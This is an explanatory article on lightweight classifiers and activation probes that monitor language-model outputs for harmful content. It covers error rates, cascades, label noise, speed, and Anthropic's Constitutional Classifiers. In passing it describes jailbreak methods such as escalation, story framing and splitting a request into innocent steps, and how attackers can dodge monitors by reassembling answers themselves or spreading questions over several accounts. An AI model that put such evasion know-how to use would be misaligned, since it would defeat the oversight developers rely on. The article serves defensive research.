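# Small non-generative classifiers as continuous monitors of language model outputs

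## What a non-generative output classifier is, and how its errors are counted

A non-generative classifier is a machine-learning model that takes an input, such as a piece of text, and returns a score or a label in one pass, without writing any text. Companies that deploy large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use these classifiers to catch responses that break their rules, such as instructions for making a weapon or help with breaking into a computer network. The classifier runs alongside the deployed model on every exchange with a user, so it has to use little compute, and it is usually much smaller than the model it monitors. The main alternative is to prompt a language model to judge the response, often the same model that wrote it or a closely related one.

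Developers also train the deployed model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give content it was trained to refuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gives the weakness of refusal training as the reason for adding a monitor. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) names two safeguards that act at deployment: monitoring, and control over who may use a model.

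### Where a monitor can sit

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It passes the tokens of the prompt through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model uses the activations at the last position to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. It then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a 500-token response takes 500 steps.

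A monitor can check the prompt before the model starts responding. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of defences against jailbreaks, that this saves the computation needed to answer. However, a prompt that hides its purpose can get through. A monitor can also check the finished response, where any harm is visible in the text. The user then has to wait too, unless the company shows the response first and checks it afterwards. A third option is to score the response while the model is still writing it and stop the model partway, but the monitor then has to judge unfinished text and has many chances per response to raise a false flag.

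Monitors also differ in how much context they get. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes attackers who had the deployed model disguise its answers so that they looked harmless unless one also read the prompt. The remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges a response together with the conversation that led to it.

### From input to score

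A text encoder is a network that reads a whole text in both directions, so the numbers it computes for an early word can depend on later words. A language model that writes text instead works from left to right. To classify an exchange, the monitor splits it into tokens, runs them all through the encoder once, and takes from the result a single vector, a list of numbers that represents the whole text. A classification layer multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns this sum, which can be any number, into a score between 0 and 1. Sums of −3, 0 and 3 give scores of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the monitor flags the exchange.

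Training on labelled examples sets the weights. For each example, the training program computes a loss, −log(p) if the example is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless, where p is the score. A harmful example with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The program then adjusts the weights in both the encoder and the classification layer to reduce the total loss. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained such encoders with 150 million and 400 million parameters, the learned numbers in a network. Large language models have billions, and the largest have hundreds of billions or more.

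Logistic regression on embeddings trains only the last step and leaves the network before it unchanged. An embedding model, trained to give similar vectors to texts of similar meaning, turns the exchange into a vector x. The classifier is then the formula p = σ(w·x + b), where w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. If the vector has 1,000 numbers, the classifier has 1,001 parameters, so training and retraining it takes very little compute. The fixed embeddings also limit what the classifier can learn. A request to spread a computer virus and a question about how to stop one share a topic, and if the embedding model gives them nearly the same vector, no choice of weights will separate them well. Wang and colleagues list several published monitors that put a simple classifier of this general kind on top of ready-made embeddings, including one that uses a random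 forest (a vote among many decision trees) instead of logistic regression.

An activation probe does without a separate reading of the text. It is a small classifier trained on the activations of the model it monitors, which that model computes anyway. In the set-up of Kramár and colleagues, the deployed model processes the text as usual, and the monitor copies the activations of each token at one layer near the middle of the stack. The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations by the same list of weights, averages the results over all n tokens, adds a constant and applies the sigmoid:

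p = σ( (1/n) · Σ w·x_j + b )

Here x_j stands for the activations of token j, and the score is compared with the threshold as before. A probe can also score each token separately instead of averaging over the whole text. Cunningham and colleagues start from a probe that computes p_t = σ(w·x_t + b) at every position, so a verdict is available after each new token. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), from the company Reflection AI, describes a probe that also scores every token but carries a running summary forward, so that each score reflects the earlier conversation. This probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with 501 billion in Beam, the model it monitors.

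A probe needs access to the deployed model's internals, so a firm that rents a model over the internet and receives only text cannot run one. Each probe also works with only one model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in its 2025 report on safeguards that developers generally have to retrain probes for each new model version, though the retraining can be quick. A text encoder or an embedding classifier can monitor any model whose output it receives.

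All of these classifiers need labels, which often come from a large language model. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe entirely on labels that language models produced in a slow offline procedure, with many questions about each passage. A small classifier trained this way learns to imitate a large judge model. The company then doesn't have to run the judge on every exchange, but its classifier inherits the judge's criteria for harm, including its mistakes.

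### Judges that write, and models that judge themselves

A prompted classifier is a general language model instructed to judge whether a text breaks a rule. In the procedure Kramár and colleagues describe, the model receives the text appended to a fixed detection prompt and writes an answer, and a program extracts the verdict. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) to write a safety label. The best-known early example is Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built at Meta from a language model with seven billion parameters. Its input contains the rules in plain words, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's. It writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories violated.

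Because the rules are part of the input, a company can change them by editing a paragraph. Changing what an encoder or a probe detects requires collecting new labels and training again. The written verdict can also come with an explanation, which helps a human reviewer. But Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every exchange with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service.

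The line between judges that write and classifiers that score is blurry. Inan and colleagues point out that the probability Llama Guard assigns to its first output token can serve as a score, without any need for the text. Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic language model, as a classifier and set thresholds on it as they would for any other classifier. A language model that returns a single score in this way works as a non-generative classifier, but it still takes a language model's compute to run, so for most practical purposes the size of the network matters more than its label.

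Self-monitoring means judging a model's output with the same model, or with another model of the same family. Wang and colleagues give the example of Self Defense, a method in which the target model assesses the safety of its own responses and explains its finding. The arrangement can vary in ways that are easy to overlook:

- **The same model in the same conversation.** The company adds one more turn and asks whether the answer above was acceptable. The model's input still contains everything that led to the answer, including any text that a user planted to steer it, and the conversation presents the answer as the model's own.
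- **The same model in a fresh context.** The company starts a new conversation and pastes in the exchange as a document to assess. The weights are identical, but nothing marks the text as the judge's own work.
- **A sibling model.** The company gives the document to a smaller, larger or newer member of the same family. Siblings probably share a good deal of training data and method, and so may share blind spots, but they are not the same network.

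Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Flash and Pro judge prompts addressed to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the judges were the same model in a fresh context and two of its siblings. Their work covers only prompts, not responses. An activation probe depends on the monitored model's internals, but it is not self-monitoring in this sense, because nobody asks the model for a judgment and the probe is trained to detect harm from labeled data.

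### Counting errors

Lowering a monitor's threshold makes it catch more harmful exchanges but also flag more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Google's guidance for developers recommends adjusting the threshold until the balance between missed harms and false alarms suits the application.

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false negative rate is the share it misses, so the two add up to one. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Because these last two measures have different denominators, a low false positive rate does not guarantee high precision, though people often confuse the two. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

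Suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,899 | 9,989,101 | 10,000,000 |

The monitor raises 900 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. Its precision is 900 / 10,899, or about 8%. In general, with recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b,

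precision = r·b / ( r·b + f·(1 − b) ).

When b is tiny, harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by so much that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more false flags than true ones. For half its flags to be correct, this monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false flag per 11,000 harmless exchanges.

These numbers are invented, but the base rate is plausible. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found that 0.04% of sampled user prompts at OpenAI included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful content with threats. At those rates, the same monitor would have a precision of about 26% and 13%, respectively. On a test set in which half the examples are harmful, as is roughly the case in many research benchmarks, the same monitor would have a precision of 99.9%.

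Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is of even less use here. The monitor in the example is 99.90% accurate, while one that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. Markov and colleagues ran into this problem when they audited their human labellers, because agreement between labeller and auditor could be arbitrarily high simply because nearly everything was harmless. They switched to the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and ignores harmless cases that are correctly passed. F1 also depends on the base rate. The example monitor has an F1 of 0.15 on real traffic and 0.95 on the balanced test. Researchers who want a figure that depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate often report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC measures how well a classifier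 ranks cases, not how many false flags it will raise in use.

A false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which harmless examples it was measured on. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation examples. At 5%, the 10 million exchanges above would produce half a million false flags, but the real number would probably be lower because the validation examples were chosen to be challenging, and ordinary traffic contains far fewer requests that resemble an attack. Kramár and colleagues account for this difference by measuring separate false positive rates for near-misses and for random traffic.

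Production figures are easier to interpret. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a 0.38% rise in refusals, or about 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 from Anthropic's chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues later found that a newer system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. A flag rate counts both true and false flags, so it gives an upper limit on the false positive rate without requiring labeled traffic. It doesn't measure recall. At a base rate of 0.01%, a sample of 5,000 conversations would probably contain no harmful cases, so researchers measure recall on collections of known attacks, which may differ from what real attackers do. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it meets in use.

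Developers disagree about which error matters more. Jeon and colleagues treat the false negative rate as the safety-critical figure because they consider a missed harmful response worse than a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues choose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of both error rates, with the heaviest weight on false positives in ordinary, unrelated traffic. Each choice makes sense for its setting, since a benchmark of attacks contains few harmless exchanges, while almost all exchanges in a product with hundreds of millions of users are harmless.

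### What to do with a flag

These error counts matter differently for the two usual responses to a flag. If the company blocks automatically, the example produces 900 correct blocks and 9,999 refusals of harmless exchanges. Those refusals affect one harmless exchange in a thousand, and the user can usually rephrase and carry on. For automatic blocking, the false positive rate is therefore the figure to control, and a precision of 8% may be tolerable. Blocking also stops harmful content before it reaches the user. But some users, such as security researchers and toxicologists, ask ordinary questions that resemble harmful ones, and they will be refused far more often than one time in a thousand.

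If the company sends flags to human reviewers, precision and the total number of flags matter most. The reviewers must read 10,899 exchanges to find 900 true cases, which takes about 360 hours at two minutes per exchange. The Frontier Model Forum calls human review inherently slow and hard to scale, and adds that it exposes users' conversations to strangers. Review also tends to happen after the user has received the response, but it provides a check before the company does anything more serious. The Forum's list of interventions ranges from blocking a response to ending a session to calling in law enforcement. At a precision of 8%, about eleven out of twelve flags are mistakes, so it would be indefensible to close accounts because of a flag alone.

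A cascade improves precision without running a compute-heavy judge on every exchange. A classifier that needs little compute scores every exchange and sends only some of them to a classifier that needs more. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the probe's score. The system lets the exchange through if the score is at or below τ₁ and flags it at once if the score is at or above τ₂. A prompted language model decides the cases in between. They trace the idea to work by Viola and Jones in 2001. Cunningham and colleagues use a single threshold and send every exchange that scores above it to the second classifier. Because a flag at the first stage leads to another check rather than a refusal, the first stage can tolerate many more false positives, so a weaker model is good enough.

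If a first stage with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% screens the same 10 million exchanges, it passes on 950 harmful exchanges and about 500,000 harmless ones. The second stage then handles about 5% of the traffic, with a base rate of 0.19%, nineteen times the original. If it has the recall of 90% and false positive rate of 0.1% from the earlier example, it flags 855 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones, for a precision of 63%. This estimate is too optimistic because harmless exchanges that one classifier wrongly flags are often those that another would also flag, so the second stage's false positive rate will be higher than it would be on ordinary traffic. The second stage also never receives the 50 harmful exchanges that the first stage misses.

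### Early history, 2022–2023

Classifiers of this kind began as tools for moderating what people post online. Perspective API, from the Google unit Jigsaw, scored comments for toxicity. In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, Markov and colleagues described OpenAI's moderation system, which covered both what users sent to its language models and what the models wrote. To make a non-generative classifier, they replaced the final layer of a small GPT language model, which would have chosen the next token, with eight small networks. Each scored one category: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and severe forms of the first three.

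Much of the 2022 paper deals with the rarity of harmful examples. A random sample of traffic contained so few that labelling it was mostly wasted effort, so the team used the current classifier to pick out exchanges with high or uncertain scores and had people label those. In one comparison, this raised the share of self-harm examples in the data from 0.09% to 1.85%. The other difficulty was distribution shift. A classifier trained on public data scored 0.06 for self-harm on production traffic, on a scale where 1 is perfect precision at every level of recall. Adding synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled production samples raised the score to 0.62. Earlier versions of the classifier also sometimes responded to the wrong cues, giving high hate scores to sentences that merely contained the word "black", including one about cats.

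In December 2023, Inan and colleagues criticised such tools as safeguards for chatbots. The tools did not distinguish between a user asking for something and a model providing it, and each enforced a fixed policy. Customers could not retrain them because they were available only through an online interface. The underlying models were also small, which in the researchers' view limited what they could do. Llama Guard addressed these problems by taking its rules in the prompt, treating prompts and responses as separate tasks, and using a larger model whose weights anyone could download. The team used only 13,997 labelled prompts and responses for training and testing. Llama Guard matched or beat the moderation tools then available on two public benchmarks, one of them OpenAI's own, but it needed a seven-billion-parameter language model to do so.

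## Text encoders tested against language-model judges

A year after Llama Guard, Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024) reported similar results in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*. Their text encoder had 67 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Llama Guard. They fine-tuned it to give safe and unsafe texts clearly different vectors, then trained a small neural network to classify the vectors. Their system reached an F1 of 0.89 on AEGIS, a set of human-labelled conversations published by the chipmaker Nvidia. The best guard models in their comparison, one of which had 43 billion parameters, did no better.

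The comparison favored the encoder. Zheng and colleagues removed the examples that annotators had marked as ambiguous, while the figures for most of the other models came from an earlier paper that counted those examples as unsafe. They also trained and tested on the same dataset, and they focused on user prompts rather than model outputs.

In June 2026, Jeon and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC ran a harder test. Their encoders had to judge responses, many from models under attack, and the test questions came from benchmarks the team had kept out of the training data.

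### Seven judges as teachers

The team took 9,968 prompts from 14 datasets and sent them to 16 language models from six companies. It sent some prompts as single questions. For the rest, a Claude Haiku model planned a multi-turn conversation in advance, using one of three techniques. Escalation opens with harmless small talk and makes each request a little more sensitive than the last. Context manipulation wraps the harmful request in a story, an academic analysis or a professional scenario. Decomposition splits the harmful request into four questions that each look harmless, then has the model combine its answers. This produced 563,216 prompt-response pairs.

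Seven automatic judges then labelled every pair. Two were guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, and five were prompted classifiers, mostly from published safety benchmarks. A pair counted as harmful if more than half of the judges that returned a verdict labelled it harmful. The team fine-tuned two encoders on these labels, one with 150 million parameters and one with 400 million, both from the openly published Ettin family. They put all the responses to a given question in either the training data or the validation data, so that an encoder couldn't score well by memorising questions.

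The final test used 1,400 items from two further benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate. Four recent models answered them under the same four kinds of prompting, which gave 42,899 usable pairs. The encoders had not seen these questions in training, but their training data did include the same attack methods and responses from two of the four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The test therefore involves less distribution shift than a company would face when attackers invent a new method.

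### Better F1 or fewer misses

The results below are for the full held-out set, in order of F1.

| Judge | Underlying model | F1 | Precision | Recall | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.767 | 0.743 | 0.792 | 20.8% |
| SorryBench | GPT-4o-mini | 0.706 | 0.585 | 0.888 | 11.2% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.615 | 0.781 | 0.507 | 49.3% |
| Ettin encoder | 150M parameters | 0.547 | 0.519 | 0.578 | 42.2% |
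| Ettin encoder | 400M parameters | 0.449 | 0.304 | 0.854 | 14.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B parameters | 0.385 | 0.440 | 0.342 | 65.8% |
| Claude judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.319 | 0.190 | 0.994 | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | fine-tuned Llama | 0.309 | 0.236 | 0.447 | 55.3% |
| StrongReject | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.289 | 0.172 | 0.900 | 10.0% |

Both encoders scored higher on F1 than four of their seven teachers and lower than the other three. Two of those three, the AILuminate and JailbreakBench judges, follow the official grading procedures of the benchmarks that supplied the test, which probably raised their scores.

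It looks odd that the smaller encoder has the better F1 when it misses almost three times as much. Counting cases explains it. The published rates imply that about 4.8% of the test pairs counted as harmful, or 480 in every 10,000. Of those 480, the 150M encoder catches 277 and misses 203, and it raises about 257 false flags. The 400M encoder catches 410 and misses only 70, but raises about 939 false flags. F1 can be written as

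F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false flags and FN the number of misses. A false flag and a miss count the same. The larger encoder catches 133 more harmful responses at the price of 682 more false flags, about five for each extra catch, and so its F1 drops. A company that thinks a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false flag should still prefer it.

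Jeon and colleagues credit the lower miss rate to the larger network, but much of the gap may come from where the two thresholds fell. They report an AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, of 0.939 for the 150M encoder and 0.929 for the 400M one, so the smaller network ranked cases slightly better overall. They don't compare the two at an equal false positive rate, which would settle the question.

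The false positive rates work out to roughly 2.7% and 9.9%. Ordinary traffic would trigger fewer flags than these attempted attacks, but 9.9% is still far too high for automatic blocking. Jeon and colleagues recommend encoders as the first stage of a cascade, where misses matter more than false flags. The 400M encoder's setting suits that role better, despite its lower F1.

A monitor that acts alone should be judged by its recall at a low false positive rate. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) compared a 395-million-parameter encoder with GuardReasoner, a one-billion-parameter guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Their F1 scores across public benchmarks were similar, at 0.829 for the encoder and 0.821 for GuardReasoner. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless cases, the encoder caught 44.8% of harmful cases and GuardReasoner caught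 10.1%. Na attributes this gap to GuardReasoner's probabilities clustering near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to rank cases by how likely they are to be harmful.

The written reasoning did not improve accuracy either. Na trained the same Llama model with and without it, and F1 was 0.814 both times. Na concedes that these benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. An encoder that catches 44.8% at that setting still misses more than half.

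### Requests split over several turns

The 150M encoder did worst on decomposition, where it missed 50.6% of harmful cases, compared with 30.5% when the attacker simply asked. Jeon and colleagues point out that the encoder's input includes only the last question and answer. Without the four earlier questions, it can't detect that together they add up to a harmful request.

That explanation doesn't fit the 400M encoder, which read the same input and missed 11.6% on decomposition, its lowest miss rate for any technique. This may be because the attack's final step asks the model to put the pieces together. The last answer should then contain the harmful content in one place, where a classifier can recognise it without knowing how the conversation got there. The larger encoder also flags readily, which helps. The smaller encoder's trouble may come partly from the labels, since the seven judges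 agreed least on decomposition, barely more than they would by chance.

An attacker can remove even this opportunity by skipping the last step and assembling the answers by hand, so that no single exchange contains the harm. If the attacker also spreads the questions over several accounts, no single conversation contains it either.

Giving the classifier more of the conversation helps, but only to a limited extent. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, splits harmful tasks into innocent-looking steps and measures how many tasks guard models flag as they receive more of the steps. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4% of tasks from the first step alone and 27% from all the steps. Three sizes of another guard model, Qwen3Guard, flagged between 15% and 17% from all the steps, and the version with 8 billion parameters did no better than the one with 0.6 billion. *AgentHazard*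 attributes this to the training data, which seems right because a model trained on single harmful requests has had little chance to learn to recognize one split into steps. All of these guard models generate their verdicts as text, so the weakness is not limited to encoders.

Some newer classifiers are built for whole conversations. *DeepContext* (2026) describes one that updates a memory of the conversation with each message instead of scoring only the latest message. The system in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) keeps a compact record of how far the topic has drifted, what the model has already disclosed and whether its refusals are softening. Its developers also measure how long detection takes, because a correct flag is too late if the model has already given out the last piece of harmful information.

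### Disagreement among the judges

Everything the encoders learned came from the seven judges, and the judges often contradicted one another. The usual measure of this is Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the share of judge pairs that agree, averaged over all cases, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance, given how often the judges use each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Across the training data it was 0.23.

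The judges disagree partly because they use different definitions of "harmful". StrongReject scores how far a response complies with a forbidden request, while the Llama Guard models check it against a list of hazard categories. StrongReject and the Claude judge both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, yet their agreement was 0.03 on a two-judge version of kappa. SorryBench and AILuminate ran on models from different companies and reached 0.67. The judges' instructions evidently mattered more than the underlying model. Lim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Reliable to Expressive*, cite earlier work in which changes of style alone moved a safety judge's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points.

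Majority voting cancels such errors when they are independent. If seven judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is correct about 97% of the time. Voting helps much less when the judges tend to fail on the same cases.

There is direct evidence that language-model judges make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels on responses from attacked models. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right little more than half the time. For several kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, and when all the other judges had erred, the remaining judge was usually wrong too. These numbers overstate the problem for everyday use, because the human labels covered only responses that StrongReject had already flagged, which excluded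 the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But borderline cases are the ones where a vote among judges would need to improve accuracy.

Encoders cope well with random label errors. When Na flipped 30% of the training labels at random, F1 fell only from 0.830 to 0.806. Random errors follow no consistent pattern, so training averages them out. But if most of the judges make the same mistake, the encoder learns it as part of the rule, and more data labeled by those judges reinforces it.

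Jeon and colleagues tried to remove the noise by keeping only training pairs that all seven judges called safe or at least five called harmful. This discarded 45% of the data and raised kappa to about 0.81. They then scored the encoders on held-out pairs with similarly strong agreement. The main text reports F1 scores of 0.800 and 0.894 for the 150M and 400M encoders on this subset, but the appendix lists 0.853 and 0.900 for the encoders that appear to have been trained on the filtered labels, and 0.800 and 0.851 for those trained on all the data.

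The team concludes from the rise over the full test set that noisy labels limit the encoders more than their architecture does. The appendix supports this only weakly. Pairs on which the judges agree are also easier, so any classifier should do better on them. Filtered training also raised F1 but lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold, from 0.960 to 0.922 for the larger encoder and from 0.930 to 0.883 for the smaller. The filtered models caught more harmful responses at the chosen threshold, but they were slightly worse at ranking harmful responses above harmless ones. The subset is also unsuitable for comparing the encoders with the judges, because the judges' votes determined which pairs it includes.

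### Labels for prompts, not responses

The held-out labels have a different problem because they describe only the prompts. Jeon and colleagues took them from the two benchmarks and did not label the responses. If a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the prompt and response are still labeled "harmful" as a pair. A judge that correctly passes the refusal is therefore marked wrong, while one that flags every harmful request, whatever the response, gets a perfect score.

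The published rates do not quite fit this description, however. The two benchmarks consist mostly of harmful requests, so labels copied from the prompts should mark most pairs as harmful, but the rates imply that only 4.8% are. A share that low would make sense if the labels described the responses, because current models refuse most such requests. The paper does not resolve this contradiction, and the F1 scores in the table are only as reliable as the labels. The encoders' speed and the share of pairs each judge flags do not depend on the labels.

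The confusion is common in this field. Datasets of long jailbreak conversations differ in whether they count every attempt or only the successful ones, according to *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026). To fix this, *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) proposes giving each conversation two labels, one for harmful intent and one for harmful content. A refused request for a weapon has harmful intent but no harmful content. A company might want to log it to spot repeat offenders, but the response contains nothing to block.

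### Speed and cost

Jeon and colleagues timed the encoders and Llama Guard 4 on the same machine, with eight Nvidia V100 graphics processors. With exchanges in batches of eight, the 150M encoder had a median latency of 3.6 milliseconds, compared with 718 for Llama Guard 4. It processed 245 exchanges a second, 187 times as many as Llama Guard 4, which processed 1.3. At the machine's rental price of $22 an hour, a million exchanges would cost about $25 with the encoder and about $4,700 with Llama Guard 4, if the machine were kept fully busy.

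A user would wait longer than 3.6 milliseconds, which appears to be the time for a batch of eight exchanges divided by eight. The encoder took 15.7 milliseconds on a single exchange, and a batch of eight can hardly finish sooner than that. Llama Guard 4 took 917 milliseconds on a single exchange, so the encoder was 58 times as fast.

Other measurements of the speed gap range from large to modest. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) timed single requests on a newer A100 processor. Its encoder took 19 milliseconds, while the guard models WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, and YuFeng-XGuard, with 8 billion, took 744 and 51. A guard model's response time depends heavily on how many tokens it writes. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), which describes a different encoder despite the similar name, found that the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma answered in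 85 milliseconds, while Qwen3Guard, less than a third of its size, took 426. ShieldGemma writes a single "yes" or "no", while Qwen3Guard writes a structured verdict. The GLiGuard encoder took 26 milliseconds on these short texts.

The factor of 187 applies only to one guard model on one machine. Against a faster guard model, the encoder's advantage can shrink to a factor of less than three. Few users would notice a delay of 51 milliseconds, but a company that checks every exchange would still see the difference in its computing bill.

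### GLiNER Guard, an encoder built for production

Minko and colleagues designed GLiNER Guard, published in May 2026, as the first check in a live service. In one pass, it classifies a text as safe or unsafe, names the type of harm or attack, and marks personal data such as names and addresses, which companies often use a separate system to do. It comes in two compact versions of about 146 million parameters and a larger one, Omni, with 209 million. When many requests arrived at once, a compact version handled 194 per second on one A100. Half finished within 480 milliseconds and 99% within 900, compared with 20 milliseconds for a lone request, because requests queue under heavy load.

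As with Llama Guard, the categories are part of the input, so in principle a company could change them without retraining. In practice, the compact versions correctly sorted only 8% and 1% of banking customers' questions into categories they had not been trained on. Omni sorted 59% correctly, so a company that expects to write its own categories would need the larger version.

Across five tests of safety classification, Omni had an average F1 of 0.77, ahead of Llama Guard 3 at 0.75 and Llama Guard 4 at 0.70, but well behind YuFeng-XGuard at 0.86. All the versions were weaker on responses than on prompts. On PolyGuard, a multilingual benchmark, Omni scored 0.72 for prompts and 0.59 for responses. One likely reason is that the encoder was trained on inputs of at most 384 tokens, and many chatbot answers are longer.

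To make up for this, Minko and colleagues built a cascade in which a compact version passed cases to YuFeng-XGuard when the encoder's confidence fell below a set level. The cascade had the following results on PolyGuard.

| Set-up | Prompts sent on | Responses sent on | F1, prompts | F1, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0% | 0% | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Cascade, confidence level 0.95 | 43% | 35% | 0.77 | 0.65 |
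| Cascade, confidence level 0.99 | 62% | 58% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | 100% | 100% | 0.86 | 0.79 |

For responses, sending 58% of cases to the larger model recovered about 70% of the gap. The rest of the gap comes from cases where the encoder was confident but wrong. This is inefficient compared with cascades that send on only 5% of traffic, though a real service would probably send on less than 58% because most of its traffic is plainly harmless.

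Text encoders are not inherently weak at classifying responses. The 300-million-parameter encoder that Zaratiana and colleagues built averaged 0.83 on four benchmarks of responses, second only to Qwen3Guard's 0.84 among the seven models they compared. It did worst on XSTest, which checks whether a classifier wrongly flags harmless requests and answers that sound dangerous. It scored 0.74 there, compared with 0.89 for Llama Guard 4, which had a clearly lower average. Zaratiana and colleagues list sensitivity to harmless trigger words among the problems still to fix. The same fault led OpenAI's 2022 classifier to give a high hate score to a sentence about black cats.

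## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from separate filters to an activation probe

The benchmarks for text encoders consist of attacks collected in advance. A real attacker can switch approaches when one fails, so a classifier can do well on a benchmark and still be easy to break. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers in this way, a practice called red-teaming. The classifiers block information about making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

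Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the system in January 2026. The original version judged prompts and responses with two separate classifiers. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, then with a cascade of two exchange classifiers, and finally with a cascade that starts with an activation probe. The probe version uses about 3.5% as much compute as the original pair. There is weaker evidence that it is also harder to break, because red-teamers found few successful attacks on any version.

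### Separate classifiers for prompts and responses

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the original design in January 2025. Their main concern was universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training can't check the answers, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use.

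The team first wrote a constitution, a list in plain language of the kinds of content to allow and to block. In chemistry, for example, the list allows explanations of household chemicals and blocks help with purifying restricted ones. A language model without safety training then generated prompts and responses for the items on the list. The team translated and paraphrased these examples and added known jailbreaks to some of them. When the rules change, Anthropic can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

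Both classifiers were fine-tuned language models. The input classifier judged the prompt. The output classifier scored the response after every token, and the system stopped the response as soon as a score passed the threshold. Each training response had a single label, harmful or harmless, and the team trained the output classifier to predict that label after each token, using only the response up to that point.

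In the first round of red-teaming, classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 people spent an estimated total of 4,700 hours attacking the system. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, too much for a usable product.

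A more practical version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and covered chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, had turned up one universal jailbreak against this first generation.

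In the same experiment, Sharma, Tong and colleagues compared the trained classifiers with self-monitoring, in which they prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the exchanges. They tried a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a prompt with 32 examples. The trained classifiers, which used the smaller Haiku model, stopped more jailbreaks than any of these, with less compute and fewer extra refusals. However, the team used its jailbreak data to help choose the trained classifiers' thresholds, which may have inflated their results.

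### Judging the response together with its prompt

The meaning of a response can depend on its prompt. "Yes, the second one, but use twice as much" could be about cake or explosives. An attacker can exploit this with a prompt that gives ordinary words secret meanings, so that the response looks harmless on its own.

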